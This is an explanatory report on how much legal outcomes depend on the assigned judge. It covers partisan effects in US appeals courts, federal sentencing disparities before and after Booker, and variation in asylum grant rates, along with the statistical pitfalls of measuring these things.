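Specialised dockets can make judges appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two judges have identical standards and would each grant 70% of children's claims and 30% of adults'. If children bring half of one judge's cases and none of the other's, the judges' grant rates will be 50% and 30%. A researcher who treated the assignment as random would conclude that the judges disagree about at least 20% of claims, though they agree about all of them. Fischman notes that an immigration court may send all claims by unaccompanied children to one judge, and that assignment is otherwise random only within a given court and period.

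At Canada's refugee board, whose decisions the Federal Court reviews, a decision-maker near the lenient end approved 82% of claims between 2006 and 2010, while one near the strict end approved 16%. But the board assigns claims according to expertise in particular countries or types of persecution, so the gap reflects differences between their cases as well as between the decision-makers. Norris doubts that specialisation could explain the whole gap, but he did not use the board's decisions to measure inconsistency.

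Small samples exaggerate disagreement even when cases are assigned at random. If two judges would each grant half of all claims in the long run, their observed rates over 50 claims each will typically differ by about eight percentage points, which suggests a minimum disagreement of 8% when the true minimum is zero. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because the same error affects every pair. Fischman estimates the exaggeration by repeatedly resampling the data, then subtracts it. Sigstad used half of his São Paulo data to rank the judges and the other half to measure the gaps between them. The problem is worse when a court assigns cases in batches, since an unusual week can affect a judge's whole batch. For such courts, Chyn and colleagues advise calculating uncertainty from the number of batches.

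Cases can also move after they are first assigned. If lawyers who draw a strict judge transfer their strongest cases elsewhere, that judge's remaining cases will be weaker and the judge will look even stricter. Researchers can avoid this by grouping cases by the judge who first received them, if the court keeps a record. Withdrawn cases cause a similar problem. In the New York data, applicants were more likely to withdraw or abandon their claims if they had drawn a judge who rarely granted asylum. Many studies leave such claims out, but Fischman counted them as refusals because excluding them would remove some of the judge's effect.

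Researchers usually check how cases were assigned by testing whether strict and lenient judges heard similar people's cases. Norris found that claimants' gender, region of origin and predicted chance of success did not vary with how often their Federal Court judge approved claims. This check covers only what the court recorded, so it could miss a clerk who sent the most difficult files to the most experienced judge.

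## Does the appointing party change rulings below the Supreme Court?

The lower federal courts offer a better test of legalism than the Supreme Court, because their judges must follow its precedents, face review by a higher court and cannot choose their cases. They also decide nearly all federal cases. The courts of appeals alone decided about 50,000 in 2020.

Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, former chief judges of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), accepted that politics often influences Supreme Court justices but insisted that judges on the courts of appeals decide most cases according to law, whichever president appointed them. In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2024) tests that claim on far more cases than any earlier study. Like most researchers, she uses the appointing president's party as a stand-in for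 the judge's politics.

### Controversial cases

Early research concentrated on the D.C. Circuit because it reviews so much federal regulation. Schroeder (2002) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that opponents of a controversial federal rule usually challenge it in an appeals court, and that for environmental rules this court is almost always the D.C. Circuit. In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) found that the court's Republican and Democratic appointees voted differently when reviewing decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A judge's vote also depended on which party had appointed the other two judges on the panel.

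*Judges, Ideology, and Policy in the Administrative State*, published in 2001, applied a new method to EPA rules that this court had sent back to the agency between 1985 and 1995. Its results contrasted sharply with those of the studies that had found partisan voting. Evidence from one court's dealings with one agency cannot settle whether the appointing party changes rulings across the lower courts.

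Cass Sunstein and colleagues then studied about 5,000 published rulings from courts of appeals around the country, on subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and sex discrimination. They found differences by appointing party on many of these subjects but not all, and took the exceptions as a sign that professional discipline and legal consensus limit the role of politics. They expected much smaller differences in less controversial areas but had not tested this.

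The appointing party can matter a great deal in divisive, high-stakes cases. Beim and Kastellec, in *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, examined death penalty decisions by the courts of appeals from 1983 to 2012. They estimate that a panel of three Republican appointees was 28 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence than a panel of three Democratic appointees. A prisoner had slightly less than an even chance of relief even with three Democratic appointees.

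### Half a million ordinary appeals

Cohen's dataset covers about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including the unpublished ones that most earlier studies left out. In about 550,000 of them, one side looked weaker than the other, as when a prisoner sues prison officials. She counts a ruling as a win for the weaker side if that side appealed and the panel changed the decision, or if the stronger side appealed and the panel left the decision alone. The table shows how often the weaker side won, by the number of Republican (R) and Democratic (D) appointees on the panel.

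| Weaker side | Cases | RRR | RRD | RDD | DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 199,000 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Prisoners | 125,000 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Immigrants | 57,000 | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Individuals against institutions | 102,000 | 25% | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| Private parties against the US government | 56,000 | 18% | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| People petitioning the appeals court directly | 12,000 | 7% | 7% | 6% | 8% |
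| All | 553,000 | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% |

These are raw rates. Cohen also compares panels in the same circuit and year, adjusting for the type of appeal, the trial court it came from and the judges' sex, race and experience. In that comparison, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 13% before three Republican appointees to 20% before three Democratic ones. She describes this rise of seven percentage points as a 53% increase, which is correct but sounds larger.

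Cohen looked separately at appeals by the stronger side because weaker parties bring most appeals, so they would benefit if Democratic appointees were simply more likely to reverse. In criminal cases, and in suits between individuals and institutions, panels with more Democratic appointees reversed less often when the stronger side appealed, which a general tendency to reverse can't explain. But in about 80,000 civil cases in which neither side looked weaker, panels with more Democratic appointees reversed more often, which suggests some general tendency to reverse.

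The most important result is that party differences extend to uncontroversial cases, well beyond the subjects where Sunstein and colleagues expected them. Cohen split the civil cases between unequal parties into 47,000 on ideological subjects and 112,000 on others. In both groups, moving from a panel of three Republican appointees to one of three Democratic appointees raised the weaker side's chance of winning by about 45%. She found the same pattern in published and unpublished rulings, in all twelve circuits and under every president since Reagan. In the version published in 2025, Cohen estimates that the types of case affected make up about 90% of the total.

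Courts assign cases to panels more or less at random, so Edwards's objection that such studies leave out the record and the precedents matters less here. Scheduling causes some departures from chance, but researchers who examined them thought they were small and unrelated to politics. Cohen's labels are crude, since her "private parties" include some large companies, but such errors would normally make the difference between the two parties' appointees look smaller rather than create one. Her data can't show which party's appointees follow the law more closely.

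### What unanimity proves

About 97% of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous. Edwards took the rarity of dissent as evidence that appointees of both parties usually agree on what the law requires. But even among unanimous decisions, Cohen found that the weaker side won more often before panels with more Democratic appointees. So one panel can unanimously reach a result that another would have unanimously rejected. Still, the differences are small enough that most unanimous rulings may well have been the same with any panel.

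Researchers call the influence of colleagues on a judge's vote a panel effect. In the table, each added Democratic appointee generally helps the weaker side, but this could happen without any such influence. Suppose that in close cases a Republican appointee sides with the weaker party 40% of the time and a Democratic appointee 60%, and that the judges vote independently. The weaker party would then win a majority 35% of the time before three Republican appointees, and 45%, 55% and 65% of the time before panels with one, two and three Democratic appointees.

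Independent voting can't produce this much agreement. In this example, mixed panels whose judges voted independently would be unanimous in only 24% of close cases. Easy cases account for much of the actual 97% unanimity rate, but judges who would disagree if they sat alone must also often vote together.

One explanation is that judges dislike dissenting, so a judge who would be outvoted anyway joins the majority. This would change the recorded votes but not who wins the case.

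Deliberation could change both. A judge from the other party may persuade two like-minded colleagues by pointing out a precedent or a weakness in the argument that they would have missed. The possibility of dissent also helps, because the majority has to answer an objection that might otherwise appear in print.

The explanation that bears most directly on the dispute over legalism is the threat of exposure, or "whistleblowing". In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Cross and Tiller begin by asking whether lower courts obey precedent as routinely as lawyers assume. They theorize that a lone judge can make a majority obey it. Suppose two liberal judges want to overturn a death sentence, although Supreme Court precedent favours upholding it. If their conservative colleague dissents and explains how they departed from precedent, a higher court is more likely to review the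 case and reverse them. Knowing this, they may uphold the sentence. The conservative then has no reason to dissent, and the decision is recorded as unanimous.

On this theory, law constrains political judges only when a panel member has a motive to enforce it. A judge's threat to dissent works only if the judge's view matches the higher court's. Beim and Kastellec found evidence for part of this in the death penalty cases. When a panel decision drew a dissent, full courts of appeals were more likely to rehear it if it was liberal than if it was conservative, especially where Republican appointees were in the majority. Judges on mixed panels also almost never dissented when the majority ruled against its own usual leaning.

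Pauline Kim offered a different strategic account, in which judges respond to the preferences of their circuit as a whole. Linkous and Tiller reply in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* (2009) that this account neglects legal doctrine's role as both a threat and a means of persuasion.

In Cohen's figures, a lone Democratic appointee raises the weaker side's success rate from 15% to 16%, while a lone Republican appointee lowers it from 20% to 17%. The threat of exposure could explain why the Republican appointee has the larger effect, because Republican appointees held a majority on the Supreme Court for nearly all of these years, which would have made a lone Republican's threat more credible. But Republican appointees might also have been more persuasive, or more willing to dissent. Beim and Kastellec consider the rival explanations very hard to tell apart,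 and Cohen's figures don't show which is right.

### Reversing a trial judge from the other party

Appeals judges know whose decision they are reviewing. In *Judges Judging Judges*, a 2024 working paper revised in March 2026, Cohen and Dehejia test whether panels go easier on trial judges from their own party. They use about 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020 in which they could identify both the panel and the trial judge. They find no clear sign of this in appeals before 2000, but a small but statistically significant effect in later ones.

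| Panel, published rulings since 2000 | Reversal rate, Republican-appointed trial judge | Reversal rate, Democratic-appointed trial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 47.5% | 46.0% |

Trial judges who share the panel's party are between one and two percentage points less likely to be reversed. The panel's own party matters more: a panel of three Democratic appointees is six to nine points more likely to reverse than a panel of three Republican appointees, depending on who the trial judge was. These estimates come from a model that treats the decisions to reverse and to publish as connected, since the panel makes both at about the same time. They count partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial court as reversals. A simpler model of the published cases put the same-party advantage at 3.5 points, according to the November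 2025 draft by Cohen and Dehejia.

Judicial philosophy could explain this without favouritism. If Democratic-appointed trial judges make more liberal rulings, a panel of Democratic appointees will agree with more of them even without knowing who the judge was. Uncontroversial cases can help separate the two explanations, because judicial philosophy should matter less in them but party loyalty could still operate. In the November draft, the effect was similar in ideological and other cases, and Cohen and Dehejia concluded that political affinity was partly responsible. In the March revision, the effect appeared mainly in ideological cases, and they now think differences in judicial philosophy explain more of it. The conclusion changed with the statistical method within four months, so it isn't very reliable.

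The effect also appears when the later cases include only appeals judges nominated before 2000, so new appointments can't be the whole explanation. But the change may have come from trial judges instead. If their rulings have drifted apart along party lines, appeals judges with fixed views would agree more often with trial judges appointed by their own party.

### Trial judges and prison sentences

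In 1995, Orley Ashenfelter, Theodore Eisenberg and Stewart Schwab found that the appointing president's party had little effect on ordinary civil cases in the trial courts. A legalist would expect this result, but it may also occur because most suits settle, which leaves the judge little to decide. In a criminal case, the judge chooses the sentence, so the judge's views can have more effect.

Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, linked 546,916 federal sentences from 1999 to 2015 to the roughly 1,400 judges who imposed them. They compared judges in the same district court, where defendants' characteristics did not differ significantly with the judge's party. Republican appointees gave longer sentences for similar crimes and criminal histories, but how much longer depended on the defendant. Their estimates amount to this formula:

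extra months from a Republican appointee = 2.4 + 2.7 × Black − 1.8 × female

A man who is not Black can expect a sentence 2.4 months longer from a Republican appointee than from a Democratic one. The expected increase is 5.1 months for a Black man and 0.6 months for a woman who is not Black. The average sentence in the data was 59 months.

Cohen and Yang's preferred version compares defendants sentenced by the same judge, so a judge's overall severity cannot affect the result. Democratic appointees gave Black defendants sentences 4.6 months longer than similar defendants who were not Black, and Republican appointees widened that gap by a further 3.0 months. Democratic appointees gave women sentences 11.8 months shorter than similar men, and Republican appointees widened that gap by a further 2.0 months.

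The party difference in the racial gap doesn't by itself prove racial prejudice. It came largely from drug cases, where it was 3.9 months, and some of it could reflect different attitudes to particular drug crimes or to facts missing from the data. Cohen and Yang's preferred comparison also leaves out the official score for the seriousness of the offence. They had good reason to omit it, because judges influence that score, and Republican appointees gave Black defendants slightly higher scores, relative to other defendants, than Democratic appointees did. Including the score reduces the party difference in the racial gap from 3.0 months to 1.6.

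The Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* provided a further test. It made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding, which gave judges more freedom. If the party difference reflects judges' preferences, it should have grown after the decision. The extra racial gap among Republican appointees did rise, from 2.4 months in the three years before the decision to 4.7 in the three years after, because Democratic appointees narrowed their own racial gap while Republican appointees did not widen theirs. The evidence for a change is only moderate (p = 0.08).

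Cohen and Yang could match only about half of federal sentences to a judge. The matched sentences tended to be for more serious crimes, and averaged 59 months, compared with 47 in the full records. The party differences in months were larger for serious crimes, so they are probably smaller across all federal defendants. Prosecutors may also contribute to the differences, since they know who the judge is when they negotiate a guilty plea, but Cohen and Yang conclude that prosecutors' choices can't fully explain them.

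### Rulings on a president's policies

People most readily suspect partisanship in lawsuits against an administration. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, call politicised voting under George W. Bush "quite visible". Panels of Democratic appointees were especially likely to strike down his administration's conservative decisions.

A simple count of rulings for and against the Trump administration by appointing party is harder to interpret, because challengers can often choose where to sue and have good reason to choose courts with sympathetic judges. This can exaggerate the party difference or hide it. Suppose Democratic appointees would block 90% of policies facing a strong legal challenge and 50% of those facing a weak one, while Republican appointees would block 70% and 30%. If challengers bring strong and weak cases in equal numbers before Democratic appointees,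 but only strong ones before Republican appointees, both groups will block 70%, and the count won't show the 20-point difference between them.

Counts of rulings can also mislead, because ten lawsuits against one policy may produce ten rulings on nearly the same question, and a temporary order is a different kind of decision from a final judgment. The government chooses which losses to appeal, so the cases that reach appeals judges have been selected a second time. A sounder comparison would use appointees of both parties who were randomly assigned similar cases in the same court. Comparing the same judges' rulings under presidents of both parties would also help show whether they were reacting to the policy, the president's party or executive power in general.

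### How many outcomes party changes

In a sample as large as Cohen's, differences too small to matter to most litigants can be statistically significant. About a fifth of her cases went to panels of three Republican appointees and a tenth to panels of three Democratic appointees. With 553,000 cases, the standard error of the difference in success rates between these two sets of cases is about 0.2 percentage points if we treat the cases as independent, so a gap of half a point would be significant. With 5,000 cases, the standard error would be about two points, and even the actual gap of five points would barely be significant.

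We can also estimate how often a panel's party make-up changes who wins. Across the courts of appeals, about 20% of cases had three Republican appointees on the panel, 40% had two, 30% had one and 10% had none. Suppose two panels for the same appeal were drawn independently from this mix. The weaker side's chance of winning would differ between them by an average of 1.3 percentage points using the raw success rates, or about 2 points using the adjusted ones. Party would then change the winner in at least one or two appeals in every hundred. If that held for all of the roughly 50,000 appeals decided in 2020, party would have changed the winner in at least 500 to 1,000 of them. These are minimums, as they were for gaps between two judges' grant rates, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

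Party also matters more in published rulings, which bind later panels, than in unpublished ones. In Cohen's adjusted figures for published rulings, the weaker side's chance of winning is about 13 percentage points higher before three Democratic appointees than before three Republican ones. For unpublished rulings, the difference is about five points. Edwards and Wald are therefore probably right that party doesn't change the result of most appeals.

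## How much do sentences depend on the assigned judge?

*Individual Differences in the Sentencing Tendencies of Judges* (Gaudet, Harris and St. John, 1933) compared 7,442 sentences for common crimes, given over nine years by six judges who took turns sentencing defendants in one New Jersey county. The most severe judge's imprisonment rate was 24 percentage points higher than the least severe judge's. That gap could partly reflect changes over time, because the six did not all serve in the same years. But three of them served together for several years, and one of those three imprisoned 33.6% of defendants while another imprisoned 53.3%. With more than 1,600 cases each, two equally severe judges would typically differ by less than two percentage points by chance.

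Rotation didn't work perfectly. Lawyers told Gaudet and his colleagues that a defendant facing a severe judge would sometimes change his plea, hoping the delay would get him a different judge. If the defendants with the most to lose did this, severe judges were left with milder cases, and the true gap between judges was wider than it appears in the records. Judges didn't generally become more or less severe with experience, and there was no sign that their severity changed as reappointment approached. Gaudet and his colleagues inferred that a judge's tendencies are fairly well fixed before he joins the bench, though they called their results suggestive rather than conclusive.

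### How the Guidelines set a range

Congress tried to reduce such differences in the federal courts with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The Act created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose Sentencing Guidelines took effect in November 1987. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes how the Guidelines work. The judge looks up the sentence in a grid of 258 boxes. Each row is an offence level, which starts from a base score for the crime and goes up or down with facts such as the quantity of drugs. Each column is a category of criminal history. Each box contains a range in months, with the top at most about 25% above the bottom. For example, a defendant with little or no criminal record at offence level 26 faces 63 to 78 months.

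Judges originally had to stay within the range, with two exceptions. They could go below it for a defendant who helped prosecute someone else, but only if the prosecutor asked. They could also go above or below it if the case had unusual features that the Commission had not adequately considered. In the mid-1990s judges reduced sentences for assistance in nearly 20% of cases and departed from the range for unusual features in another 10–12%. Congress also set mandatory minimum sentences for many crimes, including nearly all drug offences, and these override a lower range.

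### Did the Guidelines bring judges closer together?

Anderson and colleagues compared the average sentences of judges who received randomly assigned cases in the same federal court office. In 1986–87, before the Guidelines, two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 they differed by 11%, or 3.9 months. The study followed the same judges across the change, so new appointments can't explain the drop.

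The gap shrank by about a third relative to the average sentence but by only a fifth in months, because sentences were getting longer. If 4.9 months was 17% of the average sentence, the average was about 29 months (counting acquittals and dismissals as zero), and by the same arithmetic it later rose to about 35. Anderson and colleagues measured only the sentences that judges announced, so time in prison may have become less equal than these figures suggest. Parole used to narrow some of the gaps between sentences, and the 1984 Act abolished it for new federal crimes.

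Paul Hofer, Kevin Blackwell and Barry Ruback measured the share of all variation in sentences that the judge's identity accounts for. That share fell from 2.32% in 1984–85 to 1.24% in 1994–95, according to Yang's *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2013). Both figures look small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes. Suppose sentences have a standard deviation of 60 months, which is a variance of 3,600. Judges' 2.32% share of that variance is about 84, which means a standard deviation between judges of about nine months. At 1.24%, it is about seven months.

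Anderson and colleagues warn that this share can change even if judges behave the same way. If Congress lengthens sentences for drug crimes, sentences vary more overall, so the judges' share falls even if they disagree by as many months as before. Still, both studies found that differences between judges shrank modestly.

Sentences became easier to predict after the Guidelines took effect. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, researchers' statistical models accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in sentences before the Guidelines and for over 80% by the early 2000s. But much of that increase follows from the rules themselves, since the offence level and criminal history determine the sentencing range.

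### *Booker* and the return of discretion

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding Guidelines violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial because they required judges to increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the Guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the recommended range, but they may choose a different sentence.

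Three decisions in 2007 weakened the Guidelines further. *Rita* let appeals courts presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, but *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it is unreasonable. *Kimbrough* allowed trial judges to reject a guideline because they disagree with the policy behind it. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges preferred the advisory system and only 3% wanted the mandatory one back.

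In 2010, Ryan Scott published the first study of how *Booker* affected differences between judges. He examined 2,262 sentences by ten judges in the Boston courthouse between 2001 and 2008. According to Yang, he found that the judge's effect on sentence length had almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, sentences from the harsh and lenient judges now differed by more than two years on average. Some judges still went below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, as they had before *Booker*, while others now did so in up to 53%.

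Scott's evidence on sentence length is weaker than it sounds. He also measured how much of the variation in sentence length the judge accounted for. In cases without a mandatory minimum, this share rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, but the later figure was not statistically significant. Small samples inflate this measure. With ten identical judges and 200 cases, chance alone would make the judges appear to account for about 4.5% of the variation. Yang also found that differences between judges had grown more in Boston than in the average courthouse.

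Yang's own study covers the whole country from 2000 to 2009. She matched sentences to judges and kept the 163 courthouses, with about 270,000 cases, where defendants' characteristics were consistent with random assignment. Her measure is the standard deviation of judges' effects on sentence length within a courthouse, after adjusting for the defendant's characteristics, offence and criminal history. A figure of five months means a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gives five months more in a similar case. The last column applies the same measure to how often judges went below the range without a prosecutor's request for leniency in return for the defendant's assistance.

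| Period | Rules | Prison sentences | Prison sentences, no mandatory minimum | Rate of going below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, stricter review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory, weaker review | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

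Yang found that the differences between judges in prison sentences doubled, from 2.6 to 5.3 months. *Booker* can't have caused all of this increase, because half of it came before the decision, when the Guidelines were still binding and Congress had just told appeals courts to review departures more strictly. In cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed about as much just before *Booker* as they did after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

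The last column fits the changes in the rules much better. Differences between judges were smallest under the strictest rules and had more than doubled by the end, an increase well beyond the margin of error. This is better evidence that the rules had been constraining judges, because judges can decide for themselves to go below the range, whereas the length of a sentence also depends on the charges.

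Yang's figures can be roughly compared with those from the 1980s. If judges' severity is normally distributed, two randomly chosen judges differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 5.3 months means an average difference of about six months. That is more than the 4.9 months before the Guidelines, but sentences had also grown longer. Six months is about 13% of 47 months, the average federal sentence between 1999 and 2015, which is between Anderson and colleagues' two estimates of 17% and 11%. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but the figures give little reason to think that *Booker* undid everything the Guidelines had achieved.

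### Thirty cities

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) extends the record to 2017 and covers 143,589 sentences by 413 judges in 30 cities. It measures each sentence as a percentage above or below the bottom of the guideline range. For example, if the range starts at 63 months and the judge gives 39, the difference is −38.1%. The Commission averaged these percentages for each judge and compared judges in the same city. This method makes the comparison less sensitive to whether one judge happened to draw more serious crimes.

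| Average across the cities | 2005–2007 | 2007–2011 | 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between highest and lowest judge | 18.2 points | 23.7 points | 27.6 points |
| Standard deviation | 5.8 points | 7.7 points | 8.3 points |

The gap between the highest and lowest judge grew in 25 of the 30 cities over the whole period, though more slowly after 2011. By the last period, it ranged from 6.9 points in Oklahoma City to 63.8 in Philadelphia. The standard deviation is a more reliable measure, because the gap depends on only two extreme judges and tends to grow when a study includes more judges. In Chicago, the gap widened after 2011 while the standard deviation fell slightly.

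If the range starts at 60 months, the national average, a standard deviation of 8.3 points is about five months. That is close to Yang's estimate, although the two studies used different measures and cases. The Commission left out about half of all sentences, including those in which a mandatory minimum equalled or exceeded the bottom of the range. Its data begin on the day *Booker* was decided, so they can't show how much the same judges differed under binding rules.

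### TRAC's comparison of courthouses

The largest reported gaps between judges come from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains sentencing records through freedom of information requests. Its 2021 report, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, covers 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. TRAC calculated each judge's median prison sentence, then the gap between the highest and lowest medians in each courthouse. The gap was at least 16 months in half the courthouses, more than 60 months in five, and zero in seven.

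In Philadelphia, one of the five, the medians of the 23 judges ranged from zero, meaning that at least half of one judge's defendants got no prison time, to 64 months. But if the severity of 23 judges is normally distributed, the highest and lowest are typically almost four standard deviations apart, so even Yang's standard deviation of 5.3 months would produce a gap of about 20 months. TRAC also made no statistical adjustment for the type of crime.

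Luck probably explains some of the agreement among judges at the seven courthouses with no gap. In TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*, which covers 2014 to 2018, none of the seven had a gap of exactly zero, and the gap in Providence, Rhode Island, was 12.5 months. Three of the seven are near the Mexican border, where judges hear many similar immigration cases and so have less to disagree about. The largest gaps seem more persistent. All five courthouses with gaps above 60 months had gaps of at least 45 months in the earlier data, although the two periods overlap by three years.

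TRAC warns that a difference between judges' sentences is not in itself an unwarranted disparity. Judges need some discretion to fit a sentence to the case, and a median sentence can't show whether they used it well. TRAC also cautions that cases aren't always assigned at random. Senior judges, for instance, may take more specialised cases.

### Do judges differ in how they treat race?

Comparisons of average severity miss pattern noise, which could arise in part because judges respond differently to a defendant's race. Cohen and Yang found that the racial gap in federal sentences depends partly on which party appointed the judge. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012), in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, looked for differences among individual judges in the state court of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They used about 34,000 felony cases, begun between 1995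 and 2001, that a computer had randomly assigned to 70 judges.

Overall, judges imprisoned 51% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants. Differences between the cases, such as longer criminal records among Black defendants, might explain that gap. But cases were randomly assigned, so each judge should have roughly the same racial gap if race affected every judge's decisions in the same way.

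To find out how much judges' racial gaps would vary by chance, Abrams and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each replacing every defendant's outcome with that of a randomly chosen defendant of the same race from the same month. The gaps of judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by an average of 7 percentage points in the simulations and by 11 points in the real data. A difference that large would seldom happen by chance (p = 0.01). It remained significant, though less clearly, when they adjusted for the type of crime (p = 0.046).

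In the study, the racial gap differed by 18 points between judges at the 10th and 90th percentiles, but chance alone would produce a difference of about 14 points. Chance and real differences add as squares, so the real difference is nearer to √(18² − 14²) ≈ 11 points. For sentence length, the racial gap varied no more between judges than chance would predict.

Abrams and colleagues can't tell which judges discriminated, or against whom. The same pattern could arise if some judges were harsh on Black defendants, if some were harsh on white defendants, or both. Their test also wouldn't detect a prejudice that all 70 judges shared equally.

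### When discretion moves to prosecutors

In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior official at the Department of Justice, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge and had concluded that "the cure is worse than the disease", as Anderson and colleagues report.

The main objection to the Guidelines is that binding a judge to the charge gives more power to the prosecutor who chooses it. Suppose one prosecutor would charge a defendant with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum, while a colleague would charge the same conduct in a way that leads to a five-year sentence. If judges have to follow the charge, they will all give the same sentence for it, and a study comparing judges will find no disparity. But the defendant's sentence will still differ by five years depending on who prosecutes. A judge with more discretion could offset that difference or make it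 worse.

Cassia Spohn and her co-authors studied judges and prosecutors in 2,686 cases from federal courts in Minnesota, Nebraska and southern Iowa. Sentences varied by up to 6.5 months between judges and by a year between prosecutors, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The comparison probably overstates prosecutors' influence, because they often specialise, so some of the year may come from the cases they handle. Yang also suspects that prosecutors contribute to the differences between judges in her data, because those differences shrink by more than a third in the last period when she leaves out cases with mandatory minimums. But those cases tend to have long sentences, so removing them would reduce differences measured in months even if prosecutors treated every case alike.

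Prosecutors may also respond to the assigned judge. The Commission notes that some may add a charge with a mandatory minimum after learning that a case has gone to a judge they consider too lenient. This would raise that judge's sentences and make the judges look more alike than they are. It would also weaken the usual defence of random assignment, which is that it spreads prosecutors' choices evenly across judges.

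Another objection is that sentences can be consistent and still unjust. Anderson and colleagues define disparity as variation that comes from which judge decides the case. The policy at issue in *Kimbrough* punished crack cocaine more heavily than the same amount of powder cocaine. By their definition, that policy creates no disparity if every judge follows it. The law professor Douglas Berman, quoted in Law360, argues that judges have generally diverged because some want to be more lenient than "indisputably overly severe guidelines".

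The Commission's figures partly support him. In Chicago, the average sentence went from 10.1% below the bottom of the range in 2005–2007 to 28.1% below it after 2011, while the differences between judges grew. But in Oklahoma City, the average went from 0.7% below to 19.3% below, and the gap between judges shrank from 32.1 points to 6.9. Judges can evidently become more lenient together. When only some do, defendants whose judges still follow a harsh guideline don't benefit.

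Judges still use the freedom that *Booker* gave them. In the nine months to June 2025, they departed from the Guidelines in nearly a third of cases, according to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025). There is less evidence on how much judges now differ from one another, because the estimates above end in 2020. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Federal Sentencing Statistics* (2026) compares districts, circuits and states rather than judges. In 2012, Marquette University Law School described an agreement between the Commission and the federal judiciary that blocked the release of data on individual judges.

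Any new estimate in months would also need to account for the changing mix of crimes. Immigration offences made up 35.7% of federal sentences in the 2025 data, and they usually bring short prison terms. If their share grows, the average gap between judges' sentences could shrink without judges agreeing any more than before.

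## How much do asylum decisions depend on the assigned judge?

An asylum judge usually chooses between only two outcomes and has no sentencing grid as a guide. To qualify for asylum, an applicant must have a well-founded fear of persecution at home because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The fear can be well founded even if persecution is unlikely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) puts the necessary chance at perhaps 10%. The judge has to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth, and then estimate a fairly small risk in a distant country.

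Many applicants have little evidence beyond their own testimony. When deciding whether to believe it, judges may consider the applicant's demeanour and any inconsistency, even one unrelated to the core of the claim, according to *Asylum* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One judge may lawfully accept detailed and credible testimony on its own, while another may lawfully require supporting evidence for it. Even an applicant who qualifies has no right to asylum, because the law allows the government to grant it but doesn't require it to. Judges also get little feedback, since they seldom learn what happened to the people they sent home and can't learn what would have happened to the people they allowed to stay.

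### Four levels of decision

*Refugee Roulette* compared decisions at every level of the system below the Supreme Court.

| Level | Who decides | Decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional asylum offices | 884 asylum officers | 133,000 | Fiscal years 1999–2005 |
| Immigration courts | More than 200 judges | 140,000 | January 2000 – August 2004 |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | Board members, alone or in panels | 126,000 | Six fiscal years between 1998 and 2005 |
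| Federal courts of appeals | Panels of judges | 4,215 | 2004–2005 |

People who apply for asylum on their own initiative make "affirmative" claims. An asylum officer from the Department of Homeland Security interviews them. If the officer turns them down and they have no other right to be in the country, an immigration judge considers the case afresh. People who ask for asylum only after the government has started to deport them make "defensive" claims, which go straight to a judge.

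A judge who hears many claims from Ethiopia will grant more than one who hears many from Mexico, even if both apply the same standards. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues therefore focused on 15 countries with many claims and fairly high grant rates. They compared officers or judges in the same office, where clerks assign most cases without regard to their merits, and then compared their decisions on applicants of a single nationality. They counted an officer or judge as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office's average. If the average was 40%, for example, an outlier granted less than 20% or more than 60% of claims.

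Outliers made up 2% of officers in one of the eight regional asylum offices and 51% in another. Officers in the office with 51% granted 15% of Chinese claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 68%. One officer there refused all 273 Chinese applicants. With a 15% chance of granting each claim, that officer would have had practically no chance of refusing all 273.

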